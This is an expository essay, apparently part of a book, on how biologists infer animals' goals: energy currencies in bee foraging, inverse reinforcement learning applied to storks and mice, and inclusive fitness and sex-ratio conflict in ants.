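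Early foraging theorists considered efficiency and rejected it, as Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994) recount in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*. An animal that spends 1 J to gain 2 J is more efficient than one that spends 3 J to gain 5 J, but it nets 1 J instead of 2. The larger net gain seems better unless spending energy is itself harmful.

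### Honeybees that leave before they are full

Honeybees often leave a feeder before their crops are full, even when the feeder never runs out. This is hard to explain if they maximize net energy gained per second and carrying nectar takes no extra energy, because a bee should then leave early only when food is becoming harder to get. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, included the energy spent carrying nectar in the calculation.

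The experimenters trained twelve marked bees to visit a patch 30 metres from the hive. The patch had three artificial flowers, each holding one microlitre of sugar solution containing about 10 J of energy, which they refilled after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long a bee had to fly before it could land on the next flower. This time averaged between about 4 and 50 seconds, depending on the bee. A bee needed about 55 flower visits to fill its crop.

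Schmid-Hempel and colleagues added up the time and energy a bee uses on a whole round trip, including its time in the hive. They assumed, from earlier measurements, that a flying bee burns about 1% more energy for every milligram of nectar it carries. Visiting one more flower spreads the energy used on the journey over more nectar, but the extra weight increases the energy used on every later flight of the trip. Efficiency is highest where these effects balance. Net rate depends more on time. The average bee spent almost four minutes in the hive between trips, so a bee maximizing net rate should make long trips to reduce the number of these stops.

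With 20 seconds between flowers, the average bee would achieve its highest net rate by visiting 55 flowers and its highest efficiency by visiting 19. By the same equations, its net rate with 19 visits would be nearly a fifth below the maximum, and its efficiency with 55 would be about an eighth below the maximum.

The bees were much closer to the efficiency prediction. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues calculated predictions for each bee, the observed numbers of visits did not differ significantly from those that would maximize efficiency (*t* = 0.43), but they differed greatly from those that would maximize net rate (*t* = 8.54, *P* < 0.001). Doubling or halving the assumed metabolic rates did not change the result. Leaving out the time in the hive brought the net-rate prediction closer to the data, but efficiency still fitted better. The agreement was far from perfect. It seemed weaker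 for bees with long gaps between flowers, and two bees predicted to differ by ten flowers typically differed by six or seven.

The same three biologists extended the model to longer journeys in 1986, using data that Josué Núñez had published in 1982. Núñez's bees filled their crops more when sugar flowed faster and when the feeder was farther away. Both currencies predict this trend once the model includes the energy used to carry nectar. But net rate matched the actual crop sizes only if the model assumed that carrying nectar used an unreasonably large amount of energy, while efficiency matched them with a plausible amount.

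### Doubts about the cost of a heavy crop

The efficiency explanation works only if a heavy crop takes a lot of energy to carry. Moffatt (2000), in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, measured the carbon dioxide that honeybees gave off while foraging freely at a set of automatic feeders. Each time the flow of sugar doubled, the bees' metabolic rate rose by about 18% and their final crop load by about 25%. The extra weight alone does not explain the extra energy use, because bees with the same crop load used more energy when the flow was faster. Moffatt suggests that a rich source raises the bee's motivation and its metabolic rate along with it.

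If load has little effect on how much energy a bee uses, the bee saves little energy by going home early. Moffatt therefore prefers another explanation that Núñez proposed, that bees carrying small loads return more often to the hive, where they exchange information about food. In a later study, *Metabolic rate and thermal stability during honeybee foraging at different reward rates*, Moffatt found that metabolic rate rose by about 4 milliwatts for each doubling of the flow and fell by about 3 milliwatts for each degree that the air warmed. The fall in warmer air suggests that bees use some of this energy to keep warm.

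Honeybees heat their flight muscles throughout a foraging trip. To find out what they gain from this, Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, recorded 504 visits by 22 bees to a feeder that supplied sugar solution either without limit or at 15 microlitres a minute. With an unlimited supply, bees in the shade kept producing about 60 milliwatts of heat until the air reached about 29 °C. Their bodies became warmer, and warmer bees drank faster. On cool days they even produced more heat of their own in sunshine than in shade. With a limited supply, a warmer body could not speed up drinking, and the bees cut their own heat production as the air warmed. Stabentheiner and Kovac conclude that honeybees maximize their rate of intake when they can, and prioritize efficiency when the flower limits how fast they can drink.

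This is compatible with the 1985 result. Allowing for the time on each flower, the bees in that experiment could collect only about one to four microlitres a minute, well below Stabentheiner and Kovac's limited supply. Stabentheiner and Kovac's other finding is harder to reconcile with the efficiency explanation, because bees that left with part-filled crops were no more efficient when the supply was limited, and when it was unlimited, fuller crops went with higher efficiency. But they measured only the stay at a single feeder, where a bee doesn't have to fly from flower to flower with a growing load. Moffatt's bees did fly between feeders, so Moffatt's result is a more serious problem for the explanation. It isn't decisive, though, because Stabentheiner and Kovac also cite research in which bees used more energy to fly with heavier loads.

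### Bumblebees on slippery flowers

For a long time, bumblebees seemed to maximize net rate. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, re-examined four studies that a standard textbook cites as evidence for this and found that efficiency predicted the results about as well. In one study, bumblebees worked their way up foxgloves, whose higher flowers hold less nectar. Net rate predicted that they would leave after the fourth flower, and efficiency after the fifth. On average they left after flower 4.55. In another study, bees should have left a plant if the first flower held less than 0.25 microlitres of nectar (by net rate) or less than 0.19 (by efficiency). The experimenter had tested only 0, 0.5 and 1.5 microlitres, none of which falls between the two thresholds.

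Charlton and Houston recommend changing the energy content of the food. Weaker nectar reduces *G* by the same proportion for every option, so the most efficient option stays the same, while the option with the highest net rate may change. If the nectar in the invented example had a tenth of the sugar, the part-filled crop would bring a net gain of 3 J in 100 seconds and the full crop 5 J in 180 seconds. A bee maximizing net rate would then go home with a part-filled crop, as a bee maximizing efficiency would.

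Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, gave bumblebees a choice of 15 horizontal and 15 vertical artificial flowers, all slippery. The bees could stand on the horizontal flowers but nearly always had to hover at the vertical ones. Hovering lengthened a typical visit from about 14 to 21 seconds but raised its energy use from 0.13 J to 1.72 J. Vertical flowers are therefore much less attractive to a bee that maximizes efficiency than to one that maximizes net rate. The researchers tested 36 bees, twelve in each of three conditions, and made 60,000 observations over six months, according to the University of Cambridge.

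When both kinds of flower held 35% sugar solution, the bees almost entirely avoided the vertical ones. When the vertical flowers held 50% and the horizontal ones 35%, most bees started on the vertical flowers but then switched, and by the ninetieth drink they chose vertical flowers only about 12% of the time. When the horizontal flowers held only 20%, the bees stayed with the vertical flowers about 99% of the time, although these bees too would have been more efficient on the horizontal ones. Pattrick and colleagues conclude that bumblebees maximize net rate.

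Their evidence against efficiency is stronger than their evidence for net rate. For the bees that kept hovering, the two kinds of flower gave statistically indistinguishable net rates, so a bee maximizing net rate could have chosen either. The researchers explain the bees' loyalty by citing earlier findings that bumblebees stay with familiar flowers when switching brings no benefit. They also warn that the conclusion depends heavily on these twelve bees, two of which did switch.

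In the University of Oxford's *New study shows how bumblebees make decisions 'on the fly'*, Pattrick suggests why the two kinds of bee might differ. Bumblebees store very little nectar, so their colonies benefit from getting sugar quickly. Honeybees keep larger stores and may prolong their working lives by working less hard.

### How one quantity can give both currencies

Net rate and efficiency need not be rival goals. Ydenberg and colleagues derive both from the total net energy that an animal gains in a day. Suppose that an animal takes in energy at a rate *b* while it feeds and spends it at a rate *c*. It can feed for at most *T* seconds a day and can digest at most *K* joules. If it runs out of time first, its net gain for the day is

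(*b* − *c*)*T*,

and it does best by choosing the highest net rate. If it reaches the digestive limit first, it feeds for only *K*/*b* seconds and spends *cK*/*b*, so its net gain is

*K*(1 − *c*/*b*),

which is largest when *b*/*c*, the efficiency, is largest.

In the invented example, the bee can make 180 trips with part-filled crops or 100 trips with full ones in five hours. Full crops give the larger net gain, 9,500 J against 8,640 J. Now suppose the bee can use only 5,000 J a day, which it can collect in time with either load. It would spend 200 J collecting this amount with part-filled crops and 250 J with full ones, so part-filled crops would be better.

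A real worker takes most of its nectar to the hive, so its own digestion doesn't limit how much it can deliver. It does limit how much energy the worker can spend day after day, and if this is the limit that matters, the worker delivers most by being efficient. If time is the limit, the worker must also keep some time for feeding itself, and the best behaviour lies between the two currencies. It is close to efficiency when self-feeding is slow and moves towards net rate as self-feeding gets faster. For starlings collecting food for their chicks, Ydenberg and colleagues calculated that the best time to spend in a patch of food falls from 170 to 70 seconds as the net rate of self-feeding rises from 5 to 40 watts. They propose testing the theory by changing how fast an animal can feed itself. (Stabentheiner and Kovac cite this theory but swap its two limits, linking limited energy with net rate.)

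Schmid-Hempel and colleagues had proposed a lifetime limit on a worker's foraging. The more a honeybee flies, the more its flight metabolism deteriorates, until it can no longer forage. Eating more honey does not reverse this. Suppose a worker can spend 1,000 J on foraging in its lifetime. With the invented numbers, it would bring home 25,000 J if it part-filled its crop on each trip, but only 20,000 J if it filled its crop. The early theorists' objection to efficiency fails here because spending energy itself harms the worker. Selection can favour a worker that saves energy in this way, even though it rarely breeds, because it shares genes with the relatives it feeds.

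The lifetime total is still only a stand-in for fitness. Charlton and Houston point out that delivering the most energy doesn't necessarily maximize the rate at which the colony produces new workers. Sugar that arrives early could be worth more, since the colony can use it to raise bees that gather more sugar.

The currencies therefore form a chain like the one in Neander's story about antelopes. Greater efficiency on each trip increases what a worker delivers in its lifetime, which helps the colony grow and so spreads the worker's genes. Experiments on crop size can distinguish efficiency from net rate, because the two predict different numbers of flowers visited, but not from lifetime delivery under a fixed energy budget, which predicts the same number as efficiency.

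### Blaming the constraints

When bees do not behave as a currency predicts, a biologist can give up the currency or decide that the assumed constraints were wrong. In 1986, a defender of net rate could have kept it by assuming that carrying nectar took a lot of energy. A defender could also argue that the bees were maximizing net rate as far as the need to exchange information allowed. Biologists can test many of these assumptions, for instance by measuring the energy that loaded bees use, and this is how Moffatt's results came to count against efficiency. But they can never test every constraint that someone might propose.

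Explanations of the difference between honeybees and bumblebees could also be made to fit either result. A limited lifetime budget would explain why honeybees are efficient, and small nectar stores would explain why bumblebees aren't. But when Ydenberg and colleagues mention a fixed lifetime budget, they cite a study of wing wear in bumblebees, so the same budget could have explained efficiency in bumblebees if they had proved to be efficient.

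### Many rewards for one behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) start from an agent's policy, a rule that gives its action in every situation, and look for a reward function that the policy maximizes. A reward function assigns a number to each state or event. They suggest that the method could reveal what a natural system is optimizing. The currency method does something similar with a short list of candidates.

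They found that even when we know the whole policy and assume it is optimal, a large set of reward functions fits it. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every policy equally good. To narrow the set, they choose a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule is convenient, but an animal's actual reward need not follow it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed.

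Some of the ambiguity, such as whether every reward is doubled, is harmless because it does not change which option is best. Observers can remove some of the rest by watching the agent in different environments, as Schmid-Hempel and colleagues did when they varied the gap between flowers.

That works only if the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the policy.

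Suppose a bee always visits the number of flowers that maximizes efficiency, however far apart the flowers are. It may want efficiency and be good at achieving it, or it may want the lowest possible efficiency but always do what it likes least. It may also want nothing and have a fixed response to every situation, or want, at each moment, to do exactly what it then does. Observing it in more environments will not show which description is correct, because all four predict the same behaviour everywhere.

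Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't rule out the strange descriptions. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. The description of the perverse bee is just the ordinary one with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. Describing the bee that wants nothing, or the bee that wants whatever it does, takes little more than describing the behaviour itself, which every candidate has to reproduce anyway.

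Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of human aims and errors would be longer than these strange ones. They support this mainly with evidence about human biases, so it may not hold for bees. "Maximizes efficiency" could be as short as any of its rivals but not much shorter, because a short description of a goal and a planner is also a short description of the behaviour they produce. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer goals from behaviour, we need what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

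### What natural selection can supply

Natural selection looks like a good source for these assumptions. Foraging bees descend from colonies whose workers brought home enough sugar, so in ordinary conditions their foraging probably serves the colony. This is a good reason to test currencies based on energy before others, such as the number of yellow petals a bee sees. It is also a reason to look for a hidden constraint or an unfamiliar environment when a bee does something wasteful, before concluding that bees prefer to waste energy.

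Selection acts on what bees do and on the resources their bodies need to grow and run. If one bee wants efficiency and another wants the opposite, but they behave identically and their brains need the same resources, neither leaves more descendants. So knowing that selection favoured a behaviour supports claims about the bee's as-if goal much more than claims about any goal represented in its brain.

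Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal to infer how people plan by treating their seemingly irrational behaviour as rational in our ancestors' environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it equates what people want with what selection favoured, and they are certain that the two differ. Biologists studying bees avoid part of this difficulty by testing intermediate currencies instead of fitness itself, but they must then separately justify the link between the currency and fitness.

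### Rewards inferred from tracking data

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to wild animals, inferring reward functions from the GPS tracks of 79 white storks during autumn migration. The tracks cover 140 bird-seasons and 10,343 day-to-day moves. The paper divides the route from western Europe to Africa into squares 20 kilometres across and treats each day's move as a choice between staying put and flying in one of eight compass directions. Its model lets birds differ in what they find rewarding and in how consistently they choose the more rewarding move. A parameter called temperature sets this consistency, with higher values making a bird's choices more random.

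The best model had four reward functions and three temperatures, though a model with three reward functions fitted almost as well. One reward function rewarded flying south-west, and the birds that matched it had a mean age of 0.17 years, so most were on their first migration. Another rewarded staying in the north, and the birds that matched it had a mean age of 2.4 years. The probability that a bird belonged to this northern group was about 11 percentage points higher for each additional year of age.

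The storks' tracks are not enough to estimate both the size of the rewards and the temperature. Doubling every reward and the temperature leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so a bird with strong preferences that chooses carelessly looks the same as one with weak preferences that chooses carefully. Zhu and colleagues therefore fix the scale of the rewards in advance, which is a reasonable convention but is not inferred from the tracks.

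The choice of features matters more for the level at which we describe a stork's goal. Zhu and colleagues built the reward functions from a bird's expected position and whether it stayed in place, so the method could detect a preference for the north but not for food. Yet one explanation they offer for the age difference is that older storks may be able to stay because they win more food. They cite a study of landfills in which adults ate nearly four times as much as juveniles in the main feeding areas. If this explanation is right, old and young storks may have the same goal but different access to food. Closing the landfills might then send the older birds south, although the fitted reward function would predict that they stay.

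Measurements inside the animal could help choose between such descriptions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar method to mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards, and compares the inferred rewards with recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger that neuroscientists associate with reward. The inferred rewards matched the dopamine best when the model allowed the reward for an event to vary randomly, with a lopsided distribution. Such a comparison could count against a reward function even if it fits the animal's movements perfectly. But it assumes that dopamine tracks what the mouse finds rewarding. Earlier work gives this assumption some support, because a simulated agent that received the recorded dopamine as its reward reproduced the mice's sequences of behaviour.

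## Sterile worker ants: the goal of the gene, the worker or the colony

The workers of some ant species have no working ovaries. Such a worker cannot have offspring, so it cannot be maximizing their number. But it can affect how many young its mother, the queen, produces, and those young carry many of the worker's genes. A biologist looking for the worker's as-if goal could choose the spread of a gene that the worker carries, the worker's inclusive fitness, or the success of the colony. The same behaviour usually serves all three goals, but how much food a colony should use to raise males depends on which goal is chosen. Biologists can measure how much it actually uses.

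### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring. Genes for helping spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, define relatedness as the probability that the recipient has a given gene if the helper has it. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, use a more general statistical definition: how much likelier an animal's partner is to carry the gene when the animal itself carries it than when it does not.

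In most animals, full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2. If a bird gives up one chick of its own and its sister raises three extra chicks as a result, then *rb* is 1.5 and *c* is 1, so genes for helping become more common. If the sister raises only one extra chick, *rb* is 0.5 and they do not.

Hamilton calculated an animal's inclusive fitness by counting its offspring, subtracting those it owed to the help of others, and adding the offspring its relatives had because of its help, weighted by relatedness. Suppose a bird raises four chicks, one thanks to a neighbour, and its full sister (relatedness 1/2) raises six, three thanks to the bird. The bird's inclusive fitness is 3 + (1/2 × 3) = 4.5.

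A common mistake is to add up all the offspring of all the relatives, which here would give 4 + (1/2 × 6) = 7. This total includes three chicks that the sister would have raised anyway. An animal with many fertile relatives would therefore score highly without doing anything for them. This method also counts some chicks twice, once for the parent and once for the helper. Gardner (2017) points out in *The purpose of adaptation* that Hamilton's version includes only effects under the individual's control, which is why it can serve as the individual's goal.

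### Why a worker and its queen should disagree

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilized eggs become females and unfertilized eggs become males. A male therefore has only one set of genes, all from its mother, and puts the whole set into every sperm. Take any gene in a worker whose mother mated once. There is a half chance that it came from the father, in which case every sister has it and no brother does. There is also a half chance that it came from the mother, in which case any particular sister or brother has it with probability 1/2. The worker's relatedness to its siblings is therefore:

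- to a sister, (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4
- to a brother, (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4

The queen puts half its genes into each egg, so its relatedness to sons and daughters alike is 1/2.

Worker ants are more closely related to their sisters than they would be to their own young, but Trivers and Hare show that this alone does not explain why workers gave up breeding. A worker that puts equal effort into sisters and brothers has an average relatedness of 1/2 to the young it raises, the same as to its own offspring. It gains from the ants' system of inheritance only if it can favour sisters, or replace some of its brothers with its own sons or its sisters' sons.

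How far it should favour sisters depends on what other colonies are doing, because males have more mates each when they are scarce. Every mating involves one male and one female, so the males of a generation have as much reproductive success in total as the females. Let *F* be the amount of food that the whole population spends on young queens, and *M* the amount it spends on males. A gram spent on females then buys reproductive success in proportion to 1/*F*, and a gram spent on males buys it in proportion to 1/*M*. For a worker, the two are equally worthwhile when

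3/4 × 1/*F* = 1/4 × 1/*M*,

which gives *F* = 3*M*. If the population spends less than this on females, workers gain by raising more of them, and if it spends more, they gain by raising more males. Selection acting on workers therefore leads to a ratio of 3:1. For the queen, both relatednesses are 1/2, so the same calculation gives 1:1.

Queens and workers should also disagree about who produces the males, since workers in many species can lay unfertilized eggs. If the queen mated once, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to its own sons, 3/8 to a sister's sons and 1/4 to its brothers. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters and have a relatedness of only 1/8 to each other's sons. This would explain why honeybee workers eat one another's eggs and spare the queen's.

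Relatedness cannot be the only influence on egg-laying. If it were, workers whose queen mated once would prefer other workers' sons to the queen's. But Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, surveyed 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that queens produced the majority of males in most of them. One explanation they consider is that colonies are less efficient when workers lay freely, so workers gain by stopping each other from laying.

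### What ant colonies produce

Trivers and Hare collected counts of winged males and females from the nests of 21 ant species that have one queen per nest. They multiplied the number of each sex by the dry weight of an individual to estimate how much the ants invested in that sex. All 21 species invested more in females, from 1.57 to 8.88 times as much as in males.

For comparison, they used insects in which the members of the nest have different interests. Slave-making ants raid the nests of other species and carry off the young, which grow up to care for the raiders' brood. The slaves are unrelated to this brood, so natural selection has not shaped them to favour a 3:1 ratio in it, and the queen's preferred ratio should prevail.

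| Insects | Who raises the young | Predicted females : males | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants with one queen | The queen's daughters | 3:1 | 3.45:1 |
| Two slave-making ants | Unrelated slaves | 1:1 | 1.00:1 |
| Solitary bees and wasps | The mother | 1:1 | 1.07:1 |
| Nine termites | Workers of both sexes, with ordinary inheritance | 1:1 | 1.62:1 |

The pattern is striking, but dry weight is a doubtful measure of the resources used to raise each sex. In one ant species, a female used only about three-quarters as much energy as her weight suggested, and the same correction would lower the average for ants to about 2.6:1. A second set of solitary bees and wasps, raised in artificial nests, had a ratio of about 2:1 by dry weight but about 1.3:1 by the size of the nest cells. A bee that invades bumblebee nests and uses the host's workers also failed to fit the prediction, producing a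 ratio of about 2:1 instead of the expected 1:1.

Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman made a more basic objection in 1977. If brothers compete with each other for the same few mates, extra sons are largely wasted, and the queen, like the workers, should prefer daughters. A ratio near 3:1 would then be no evidence that workers control it. They also noted that workers' relatedness to their sisters is below 3/4 when queens mate several times.

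The second point led to a better test. When a queen has mated equally with two males, her workers' average relatedness to their sisters falls to 1/2 but their relatedness to brothers stays at 1/4, so they prefer a 2:1 ratio of investment in females to males. *Sex-allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* gives the workers' best share of investment in females as (2 + *n*)/(2(1 + *n*)), where *n* is the number of times the queen mated. This share is 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8 for one, two and three matings. The queen's best share is always 1/2.

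When both kinds of colony live in one population, they should differ much more than these shares suggest. If the population as a whole invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males, a gram of male has 2.5 times the reproductive success of a gram of female. Workers whose queen mated once are three times as closely related to females as to males, which outweighs the males' advantage, so they do best to raise only females. Workers whose queen mated twice are only twice as closely related to females, so they do best to raise only males.

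This is roughly what happens in two species of wood ant. *Sex-Ratio Conflicts, Mating Frequency, and Queen Fitness in the Ant Formica truncorum* (Sundström and Ratnieks, 1998) found that workers in a Finnish population of *Formica truncorum* raised mostly females if the queen had mated once and mostly males if she had mated several times. Keller, Sundström and Chapuisat report that in this species and in *Formica exsecta*, colonies whose queens had mated several times produced mostly or only males. In *F. exsecta*, they could collect enough queen pupae from only three such colonies. They counted a queen's mates from the genes of her offspring, and the chance of mistaking two fathers for one was 2% in *F. exsecta* and below 1% in *F. truncorum*.

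These results are harder to explain by competition among brothers, because colonies in the same population send their males into the same competition. They also do not fit control by the queen, because her relatedness to her sons and daughters does not depend on how many times she mated.

The number of queens in a colony can have a similar effect, because workers in a colony with several queens raise many females that are not their full sisters. *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development* reports that workers of the ant *Leptothorax acervorum* raise mainly queens in single-queen colonies and mainly males in colonies with several queens. *Disentangling the mechanisms linking dispersal and sociality in supergene-mediated ant social forms* reports that in a Swiss ant population, single-queen colonies released an average of 130 females and 281 males, and many-queen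 colonies 24 females and 312 males. This comparison is weaker evidence, since the two kinds of colony also differ in a large block of genes. The theory does not hold in all ants. In some, colonies specialize in one sex even though relatedness does not vary between them, and in others the sex ratio does not follow the variation in relatedness.

When the workers' goals conflict with the queen's, the colony has no single goal. Gardner argues that we can treat a group as an agent only if there is no selection within it. The Portuguese man-of-war, a jellyfish-like colony of genetically identical animals, meets this condition, but most animal groups do not. Some critics of inclusive fitness have denied that workers are agents at all. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the kind of model these critics relied on and concluded that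 workers are agents and that relatedness has a causal role.

### Conflict inside the organism

The worker's preference for 3:1 is an average across the genes from its two parents. The genes it got from its father are in all its full sisters and none of its brothers, while those from its mother are equally likely to be in either. A gene that acted only when it came from the father would therefore spread by making workers raise only sisters, while one that acted only when it came from the mother would favour 1:1. Some genes in mammals and plants do act differently depending on which parent they came from. Gardner argues that the parties to such a conflict are physical pieces of DNA, because the same gene variant may come from the mother in one animal and the father in another.

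The *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a group of genes that mice inherit together, harms its carriers. Mice with two copies die as embryos or, with some versions of the haplotype, are sterile if male. Yet a male with one copy passes it to 90% or more of his young, instead of the usual half, because the haplotype damages his sperm but protects the sperm that carry it. Biologists call a gene that biases its own inheritance like this a segregation distorter.

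Suppose that males with one copy of the haplotype pass it on to 90% of their offspring, females with one copy pass it on to half of theirs, and every embryo with two copies dies. In a large population that mates at random, the haplotype will spread until two-thirds of adults carry it and one embryo in five dies. In the wild it is usually rarer than such calculations predict. The deaths serve no goal of the mouse. Other genes in the same animal would spread if they suppressed the haplotype, so the animal lacks what Okasha calls unity of purpose.

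We do not always have to attribute the goal to the gene in such cases. In fire ants, workers that carry one variant of a gene called *Gp-9* behead queens that lack it, which they probably recognize by smell. Biologists usually describe this as a gene eliminating its competitor. Wilson objects that the whole worker does the beheading, so we could equally call it the worker's strategy. The objection is fair for the fire ant, but it does not apply to the *t* haplotype, which brings its carriers nothing that we could describe as their aim.

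### Whether selection maximizes anything

Even without selfish genes, it is disputed whether selection makes organisms maximize their inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual as maximising*, calls this probably the most widely believed maximization claim in evolutionary theory. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, separates four claims that people often run together:

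| | When the population has stopped changing | While it is still changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | It is at a maximum | Selection raises it |
| Individual organisms | Each has the best phenotype available to it | Selection moves the population towards that state |

None of these claims implies any of the others. Population geneticists have known since the 1960s that both claims about average fitness can be false. For example, if selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours, selfishness spreads, but everyone then has more selfish neighbours and average fitness may fall.

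Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for the claims about individuals. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, but people with two copies have a serious anaemia. In the standard model, where malaria is common, the gene settles at the frequency that maximises average fitness. But resistant parents still have some children with two copies and some with none, so many people do not have the best phenotype. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such states to the stops of a streetcar. A mutation that gave resistance without anaemia would start the population moving again, and at the final stop each individual would do as well as it can, given what others do. Birch accepts the argument but notes that it does not show that populations reach the final stop, because the right mutations have to occur before the environment changes.

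Alan Grafen has tried to connect gene frequencies with individual goals without relying on mutation. In his models, each organism has a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximize. He proves that all organisms have the best phenotype in the set if and only if selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency and does not favour any phenotype in the set, including those absent from the population. He also proves results for populations in which some or all organisms lack the best phenotype.

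The sickle-cell case does not refute this link, because selection still favours resistance there even though the gene's frequency is constant. But Birch points out that a population in which everybody has exactly one copy meets Grafen's conditions, even though its gene frequencies will start to change as soon as children with two copies or none are born. Birch first concluded that the link does not establish individual maximization, but now accepts that it does for an unusual kind of equilibrium, which real populations may or may not tend to reach. Grafen also assumes that inheritance is fair, which excludes the *t* haplotype.

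### When Hamilton's rule gives the individual a goal

Grafen's result for social behaviour assumes that losses and gains in fitness simply add together. Okasha and Martens drop that assumption in a model where animals meet in pairs and each either helps its partner or does not. They ask whether rational players with a fixed goal would choose the behaviour that selection produces.

Suppose relatedness is 1/2, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Helping spreads, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. A player whose goal is its own payoff plus half its partner's would also choose to help, since helping raises this total by 0.5 whatever the partner does. The total double-counts as described earlier, but the extra amount is the same whether or not the player helps, so it does not affect the choice. In this case, maximizing inclusive fitness correctly describes what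 the animals do.

Now suppose that help is worth less when it is mutual, so that two helpers get 1.6 each instead of 2. In a population of helpers, a rare non-helper meets a helper half the time and gets 3, and meets another non-helper the other half and gets 0. Its average is 1.5, less than the helpers' 1.6, so selection maintains helping. But a player maximizing its own payoff plus half its partner's would stop helping, because with a helpful partner, helping gives 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 and not helping gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

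A different goal fits both cases. Grafen suggested in 1979 that a player should give weight *r* to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice, and weight 1 − *r* to the payoff it gets from the partner's actual choice. In the second example, helping then scores 1.6 and not helping 1.5, the same averages that selection compares. Okasha and Martens prove that this weighted average matches the outcome of selection throughout their model. Inclusive fitness also works in the simple case, so there we cannot use the animals' behaviour to choose between the two goals.

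Hamilton's rule itself holds in the second case if we replace the fixed cost and benefit with population averages. But these averages change as helpers become more common. Okasha and Martens argue that an individual's goal has to stay fixed while gene frequencies change, or else the claim that organisms pursue it becomes trivial.

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, study a more complicated population, in which animals live in small groups and some of the young migrate. They look for strategies that no rare mutant can displace. When a population uses such a strategy, no mutant gene can give its local lineage a higher average fitness, so the gene has a well-defined as-if goal. They find no simple goal for individuals that always leads to the same strategies. The textbook version of inclusive fitness, an animal's own fitness plus that of its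 relatives weighted by relatedness, fails in general, partly because a successful strategy changes how many relatives its carriers live among. Relatedness is therefore partly a result of selection.

When selection is weak, meaning that the behaviour makes only a small difference to survival or reproduction, individuals act as if they valued three things: their own payoff, the payoff they would get if their group all did the same, and doing better than their neighbours. Lehmann and colleagues' formula for behaviour that affects fertility gives these three weights in the ratio 6:3:1 when each group has two adults and half the young migrate. Strong selection can also give individuals a goal in special cases. Grafen's 1979 quantity works again if family members interact before all the young disperse and selection does not alter their relatedness. An ant colony whose winged young fly off to mate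 elsewhere is close to this case.

### Gardner's defence of inclusive fitness

Gardner thinks that much of this criticism confuses purpose with perfection, since even a broken watch is evidently made for telling the time. His argument rests on the geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance cannot be negative, selection itself never lowers average fitness. Average fitness may still fall when selfishness spreads, but Fisher attributed this to a worsening environment, not to selection.

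When relatives interact, a gene may be associated with high fitness only because its carriers have helpful relatives who carry it too. Gardner therefore restates the theorem for inclusive fitness, which counts only the fitness effects that the individual itself causes. He concludes that the individual is the agent and that it appears designed to maximize its inclusive fitness, however imperfectly it does so. On this view, when an organism behaves very differently from how it would if it were maximizing its inclusive fitness, biologists have usually misunderstood something about its life.

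The main reply is that the direction of selection at one moment need not lead to any fixed endpoint. As Birch explains, when selection changes gene frequencies, it can also change how each gene affects fitness, so average fitness may rise or fall. The costs and benefits in Gardner's theorem are also population averages, so Okasha and Martens' objection to goals that change with gene frequencies applies to them whenever payoffs are not additive.

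Birch thinks biologists can reason about optimal behaviour without a general proof. Such reasoning is a good way to find hypotheses, but biologists should not count these as knowledge until they know enough about the genes involved. The work on sex ratios supports this modest view. Trivers and Hare derived 3:1 and 1:1 by asking what would be best for each party, and their idea led others to find the differences between *Formica* colonies, which nobody would otherwise have had much reason to look for.

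These results don't show what goes on inside a worker. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, observe that proofs of as-if maximization offer little guidance on what, if anything, animals maximize proximately. A *Formica* worker did not see its mother mate, so it must respond to some cue that differs between colonies, perhaps how varied its nestmates smell. Such cues can be a poor guide to relatedness. A *Leptothorax curvispinosus* worker that emerges in a slave-maker's nest cares for the unrelated brood there as if it were its mother's.

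## Human hunger: why people want food and not only offspring

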